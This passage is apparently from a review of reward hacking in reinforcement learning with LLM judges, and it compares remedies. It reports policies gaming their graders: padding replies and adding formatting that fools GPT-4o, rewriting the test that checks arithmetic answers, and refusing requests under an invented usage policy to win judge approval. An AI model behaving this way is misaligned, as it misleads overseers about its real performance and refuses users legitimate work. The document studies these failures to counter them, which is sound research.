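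In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in ordinary conversation. Another copy of the same model judged how closely each reply matched the meaning and content of the real one. The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two annotators then compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones. The original model's replies won 36.5% of the comparisons, while those of the models trained on the judge's scores never won.

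The trained models wrote very long replies, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless questions and sometimes offered several possible replies in parentheses. A penalty for length led to other tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training, though Gandhi and colleagues give no figures. Claude's strength may not be the only reason, because the models had never been trained against it. The tricks might also have worked less well on a weak judge that was new to the models.

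A strong judge can still be fooled, even if it took no part in the policy's training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. With judges of up to 14 billion parameters that scored without reasoning first, the policy's reward rose while the score from gpt-oss-120b fell. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, both rose, but an 8-billion-parameter policy had found a trick that fooled both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b. It refused the request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declared the refusal appropriate.

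The shortcut also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative-writing benchmark, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain the result with GPT-4.1.

### The judge's instructions and the range of prompts

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that a research team came across by accident while training four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, with GPT-4o as judge. After about 400 uneventful steps, the share of the model's answers on a separate quiz that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

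On a fixed sample at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training curves. Either way, the model had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections called "Key context", but had not learned more facts.

To test whether the layout was responsible, the team asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. GPT-4o may also have corrected some errors while reformatting.

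The team replaced the judge's long instructions, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with five lines that asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing. Hacking did not recur in any of the many later runs. This is limited evidence for short instructions, because the team also lowered the judge's sampling temperature to zero and trained other models on other data. Also, if hacking had a one-in-sixteen chance of appearing in any run, 20 further runs would all be free of it 28% of the time even with no change to the judge.

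Explicit warnings in the judge's prompt did not fully prevent reward hacking. After early models produced answers designed to trick the judge, Liu and colleagues added a rule and formatting safeguards to the prompt, but training still produced the model that invented usage policies.

The strange run was also the only one that trained this model on HotpotQA alone. Two other runs that mixed HotpotQA with mathematics and unanswerable questions stayed normal. A narrow set of prompts may make a shortcut easier to find because the same layout earns rewards at every step and no other task pushes the policy toward a different one. But HotpotQA made up only 45% of the prompts in one mixed run and 40% in the other, so those runs would have needed about 900 and 1,000 steps to reach the number of HotpotQA questions that the strange run saw in 400. A narrow set of prompts is also not enough on its own,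 since the other three models trained on HotpotQA alone and showed no sign of hacking.

### Length of training and the KL penalty

A short trial can end before the policy has found a shortcut. A 300-step trial would have missed Su's case and both of Wang and colleagues' runs with self-praise, in which hacking began much later. No number of steps is safe for every experiment, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and the number of answers in it. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same risk as a function of distance from the starting model.

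The KL penalty limits that distance, so a weak penalty presumably makes hacking more likely. These experiments provide little evidence of this because most of them had no penalty. They show that policies find shortcuts without one, but not that a penalty would have stopped them. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it had not improved their results, and Gandhi and colleagues' policy exploited its judge despite a small penalty.

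A limit on how far a policy can move from its starting point may also suit one judge but not another. By the time hacking was well under way, Wang's smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats against the 3-billion-parameter judge, and the larger policy 13.5 to 15.8 nats against the 7-billion-parameter judge. If a penalty held both policies to 10 nats without changing the path they took, it would stop the smaller one too late and the larger one sooner than necessary.

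### Runs without exploitation

In 24 of the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern took over. Twelve of these used easy problems, three started from a policy with no planted patterns, and nine had both hard problems and planted patterns. In eight of those nine, no pattern reached an exposure of 1.92, the lowest value at which exploitation occurred in any main run. In the ninth, a pattern with an exposure of 2.74 still did not spread, so high exposure does not guarantee exploitation.

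The policy never exploited one judge, xVerify, on hard or easy problems. xVerify has only 0.5 billion parameters, but its developers built it to compare answers, and it accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems. It was 98.5% accurate on ordinary answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 98.7% accurate on them but accepted a lone "{" 69% of the time, and the policy exploited it in both two-pattern runs with that judge.

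Of two other judges, the one with higher ordinary accuracy was easier to exploit. A DeepSeek model with 93.3% accuracy accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and the policy exploited this in one of three runs on hard problems. A version trained further as a verifier had 97.9% accuracy but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the policy exploited this in all three runs.

Among newer judges, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5%. The team never trained a policy against Qwen3.8-27B because its highest exposure would have been below 0.17. Its safety in training is therefore a prediction that applies only to these 14 strings, and a policy might find something else that this judge accepts.

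The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. If that judge had always accepted every pattern, the combined exposure would still have been below 0.03. At that exposure, the timing formula would put the start of exploitation after more than 10,000 steps, though this extrapolates well beyond the data. Other policies may write such patterns more often without planting, as the policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run did.

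## What reduces it, and at what cost?

A developer can limit how far training moves the policy, correct the grader, bring human writing into the reward, or remove unwanted phrases from the finished text. Each remedy has a drawback, and people read the results in only a few of the experiments.

### Limiting the optimisation

Early stopping seems to require the fewest resources of any remedy. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, using the policy from the benchmark peak instead of the final one would have avoided a four-point drop. Because the reward rises both before and after the peak, the developer can't use it to decide when to stop and has to measure a gold score at intervals during the run. Distance from the starting model is a poor substitute for that score, as the legal run in *Better Call Reward* showed.

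Human readers' preferences would be the most direct gold score. If about 200 comparisons can usually detect a 60% preference, testing five checkpoints against the starting model takes about 1,000 comparisons. An LLM judge is cheaper, but if it shares the grader's errors, its scores will peak too late or keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues' signal is based on the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no outside judge. However, they tested it only on rubrics for medicine and science.

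A KL penalty acts throughout training, and choosing its coefficient raises the same problem. Suppose the policy in the toy model can improve its plots as well as add ornament. Each unit of plot, g, adds 0.4 to both the score and the true quality, and the penalty is β(f² + g²). The policy then maximises

0.6f + 0.4g − β(f² + g²)

and settles at f = 0.3/β and g = 0.2/β. True quality is 0.6f − 0.1f² + 0.4g.

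| β | Ornament f | Plot g | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.08 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.70 |
| 0.07 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.88 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.60 |
| 0.03 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 8.7 | −1.33 |

A β of 0.1 keeps ornament at the ideal amount, but 0.07 gives better stories because the improvement in plot outweighs the excess ornament. With a β of 0.2, the prose is restrained but the plots stay thin. The score rises with each row down the table, so it can't be used to pick the best row.

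In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories, with an LLM judge's preference as the only reward and a KL coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. A larger coefficient kept the stories closer to human ones in tone, genre and similar features, but the model won fewer comparisons.

The penalty failed on a second task, in which the model solved arithmetic puzzles but could also earn the reward by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The rate of cheating stayed above 96% with each of the three coefficients. By a rough calculation, the penalty was too small. A tenth of the examples the model had learned from contained the cheat. If the model began by cheating a tenth of the time, cheating every time would give a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. With the largest coefficient, the penalty would then be only 0.023,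 compared with a reward of 1 for passing the test.

### Correcting the grader

Some fixes, such as scoring a rubric's criteria in groups or subtracting Baldo and colleagues' penalties during training, suit only one kind of grader. Others change what a reward model learns.

Length could be separated from quality with a correction like the one LMArena applies to its votes for style. The reward model would fit length as its own term, and training would use only the rest of the score. As with the votes, this can overcorrect. If longer stories deserve 0.2 points more for their extra scenes and readers overrate them by a further 0.3, the correction removes all 0.5 points. Singhal and colleagues' attempt to balance the data for length also reduced accuracy.

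Separating length also requires knowing in advance that length is the problem. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid having to list the superficial features. They have a language model name the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair with a known winner. The team then takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question, and labels each pair a tie. For a tie, the reward model minimises

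−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function. The expression is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. Suppose the two library stories appear as answers to a question about a dripping tap. Neither helps, so a reward model that still prefers the ornate one by 1.2 points has a loss of 0.86, and training pushes it to stop rewarding ornament for its own sake.

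Srivastava and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a general benchmark from 79.1% to 85.5%. They also used a pairwise version of the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and GPT-4 compared its picks with those of an ordinary reward model. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 judged the new model's pick better in 28.1% of comparisons and the ordinary model's better in 13.9%. With 32 answers, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Excluding ties, the new model won about two-thirds of comparisons in both cases, so its advantage stayed about the same as selection became stricter. Picking the best of 32 is still mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, and the team did not train a policy against the reward model.

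The tied pairs may also work poorly for fiction. A well-written sentence is still well written under the wrong prompt, so labeling such pairs as ties could train the grader to ignore good prose along with empty ornament. The pairs that differ in one quality might offset this, but nobody has tested the method on stories.

An older idea is to combine several reward models and use their average or lowest score. If three reward models give an ornate story 2.2, 1.9 and 0.8 and a plain one 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the plain story wins on the lowest score. But if all three learned from the same readers' votes and give the ornate story about 2, it still wins. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models but leaves the ones they share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) reports that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Each added model also increases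 the computation needed for scoring.

### Graders that reason before choosing

A reward model can also write an analysis of two stories before it picks one. *Rewarding Creativity* describes such a grader, which a team at Alibaba built from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters gave no reasons for their choices, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write them. The team kept about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini picked the same story as the screenwriters in either order, and trained the grader to imitate those analyses. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the grader for correct choices on the remaining pairs and on other pairs that several language models had judged unanimously.

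On 500 new pairs, the 32-billion-parameter grader agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. Fein and colleagues had found that written rationales lowered accuracy. But their ordinary reward models were trained on about ten times as many human comparisons and were already fairly accurate, whereas the one in *Rewarding Creativity* was barely better than guessing. Written rationales may help most when human comparisons are scarce.

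The team then trained a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories, using the grader's choices as the reward, and had people compare the results on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The model trained with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

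The full method in the second row changed the size of the rewards as well as the grader, so that row doesn't isolate the grader's effect. A winning story that the policy wrote with low confidence counted three times as much as one it wrote with high confidence, which should slow the growth of habits. When both models used this weighting and only the grader differed, people preferred the stories from the model trained with the reasoning grader 62.7% of the time.

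This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because people judged stories from a policy trained on the reward. But they compared only finished models, one pair of stories at a time, so the result doesn't show whether quality had peaked earlier in training or whether the stories repeated one another. The remedy also requires a large grader that writes an analysis for every comparison.

### Telling the policy's stories from human ones

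All the graders so far score one or two texts at a time, so they can't measure how often the policy repeats itself across texts. Damani and colleagues address this with a discriminator, a second model trained alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's stories from human ones.

They began with 25,000 well-liked stories from Reddit and fine-tuned the Llama model on them. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes eight stories for a prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decides whether each is better than the human story for the same prompt. Gemini also writes a short analysis of every story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. The discriminator reads only this analysis and estimates the probability, D, that a person wrote the story. The reward is

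R = D if the judge prefers the policy's story to the human one, and 0 otherwise

GRPO then updates the policy. The discriminator keeps training on recent and older winning stories alongside human ones, so it can learn to detect new habits as they form.

For a given kind of story, an ideal discriminator gives

D = h / (h + p)

where h is the share of that kind among human stories and p its share among the policy's winning stories. Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's have an ominous tone. An ominous story then gets 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story gets 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The discriminator sees one analysis at a time, but its training has taught it how common each kind of story is, so it charges the policy for overusing one.

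The discriminator only partly offsets the judge's bias toward ominous stories. If the judge passes ominous stories twice as often as others, the two kinds earn equal reward on average when about 26% of the winning stories are ominous, still well above the 10% among human stories. Without the discriminator, training would keep making ominous stories more common.

When the judge's preference was the only reward, over half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. GPT-5.5, which labelled the stories, also classed 30% as overly descriptive or overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories or those from the other training methods. With the discriminator, the stories were more varied and closer to human ones, and they beat the human stories in 22% of comparisons, up from 2%. Stories from training on the judge alone won slightly more often. GPT-5.5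 also decided these comparisons, with no human readers involved.

The paper includes a story by each model about humans who build their own portal to another realm. In the story by the model trained on the judge alone, a gate "vomited forth" a river of humanity, a long passage repeats "It was the language of", and the ending is a series of one-line pronouncements about light and darkness. The model trained with the discriminator wrote about a farmer whose brother has vanished. Its prose is much less inflated and the plot is recognisable, but the story still isn't coherent. The brother's pack and bow are missing, yet soon afterwards the farmer is repairing them.

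The method needs a human story for each prompt and an extra model to train alongside the policy. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. Giving it short analyses instead avoids this, but it can then miss an overused name or phrase that the analyses leave out. The discriminator also rewards resemblance to the collected stories, so an unusually good story that looks like none of them may lose reward.

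### Rewards learned from editors

A professional editor's changes to a model's draft show what was wrong with it more precisely than a vote between two stories does. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on paragraphs that language models had written and expert writers had edited. Each of the 1,282 pairs contains a draft and its edited version, which is presumed better, along with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each. They used 1,000 of the pairs for training.

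The best of these reward models chose the better text 74.3% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, while GPT-4o scored 40.9%, below chance. Part of the lead came from recognising machine prose. On pairs of one human and one machine text, the reward model picked the human text 99.8% of the time, and Pangram, which detects machine text without judging quality, picked it 100% of the time. On pairs of two human texts, the reward model was right 67.3% of the time and Pangram 47.3%, so the reward model had learned something beyond telling human text from machine text. It matched the public's votes on LMArena only 51% of the time, perhaps because the public and professional writers want different things.

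Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to select edits. A language model, fine-tuned on the experts' changes, found and rewrote weak phrases in a draft to produce 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the reward model's pick, without seeing aggregate scores. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from selecting among the edits. The random version had also been filtered, because the team had discarded edits that scored below the draft.

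This human test cost only about $3,000, since the writers earned $100 for every ten sets they ranked and produced 300 rankings. They agreed with the reward model 66% of the time overall, and an individual writer agreed with it about 80% of the time when the model's scores differed by more than three points.

When the method is in use, most of the compute goes to writing 20 versions of each text. Choosing among 20 gives a KL divergence of only about 2 from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would still track quality after a long run of reinforcement learning. A policy might learn to imitate the surface features of edited prose, as others have learned to do with literary prose.

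### Removing the overused phrases

*Antislop* removes overused words and phrases, the suspected results of the reward, without changing the reward itself. The method starts by generating 2,000 stories with a model and dividing the frequency of each word or phrase in them by its frequency in human text. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human writing, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" (with minor words left out) was about 1,200 times as common.

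One version of the method works while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry, a listed word, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next-best word, "Mural", 0.0005. With s at 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural", so the program lets it through. At a strength of 0.4, the method removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt required them. The cost is speed, because all the rewriting cut output by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000.

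The other version trains the model to avoid the listed phrases. Each training example contains the text up to where a listed phrase would begin, the token to avoid, and several acceptable alternatives. For example, the alternatives to "Elara" as a princess's name might be Madelyne, Nadia, Freya or Isolde. The training limits its effect on all other tokens and stops favoring the alternatives further once they are clearly more likely than the token to avoid. With a list of 4,000 phrases, this method removed 90% of their occurrences from Gemma's stories. DPO removed 81%, but lowered the quality score from 67.8 to 58.2 out of 100.

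With the gentler training, the quality score given by GPT-5 fell from 67.8 to 67.3. No people rated the stories. The small drop is reassuring about side effects, but removing nine-tenths of the overused phrases did not raise the score. GPT-5 reads one story at a time, and may not detect such phrases or may not lower its scores for them. A person who read twenty stories would surely prefer fewer characters named Elara. Gemma's vocabulary did not become more varied, scoring 97.7 for variety against 100 before training.

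### Does removing the marks restore quality?

Removing a telltale feature is enough only when that feature is the whole problem. This was true of the unwanted goblins in good explanations, so when OpenAI removed the reward for goblins, it didn't also have to add missing substance. The ornate library story would be less irritating without its cathedral and its closing line about silence, but still nothing would happen in it, because a list of banned phrases can't add a plot detail like the note that the woman's brother left in the book.

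The professional writers' rankings show that repairing sentences can improve a whole text, provided that something good replaces the weak phrase. Chakrabarty and colleagues nevertheless describe the edited results as nowhere near expert writing. Suppressing tics can also hide the underlying problem. A filter on "galactic" would have made the stories from Baldo and colleagues' policy look more varied without changing their theme. A developer who counts such phrases before removing them still has evidence of the problem.

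### The remedies compared

Early stopping and the KL penalty share a row because both require someone to find the point where quality peaks.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it was tested on | Did people judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | A gold score to choose the stopping point or coefficient | Story writing, among other tasks | No, LLM judges did |
| Pairs that differ in one quality, plus tied pairs (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model to rewrite answers | Benchmarks and choosing the best of up to 32 answers, not fiction | No |
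| A grader that reasons first (*Rewarding Creativity*) | Expert comparisons and a large grader | Reinforcement learning on stories | Yes, on 300 prompts |
| A discriminator (Damani and colleagues) | Human stories, a judge and a second model in training | Reinforcement learning on stories | No, GPT-5.5 did |
| A reward from professional edits (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | About 1,000 edited paragraphs and 20 versions of each text | Choosing among edited drafts, without reinforcement learning | Yes, nine professional writers |
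| Suppressing phrases (*Antislop*) | A list of overused phrases, and slower output or extra training | Story writing | No, LLM judges did |
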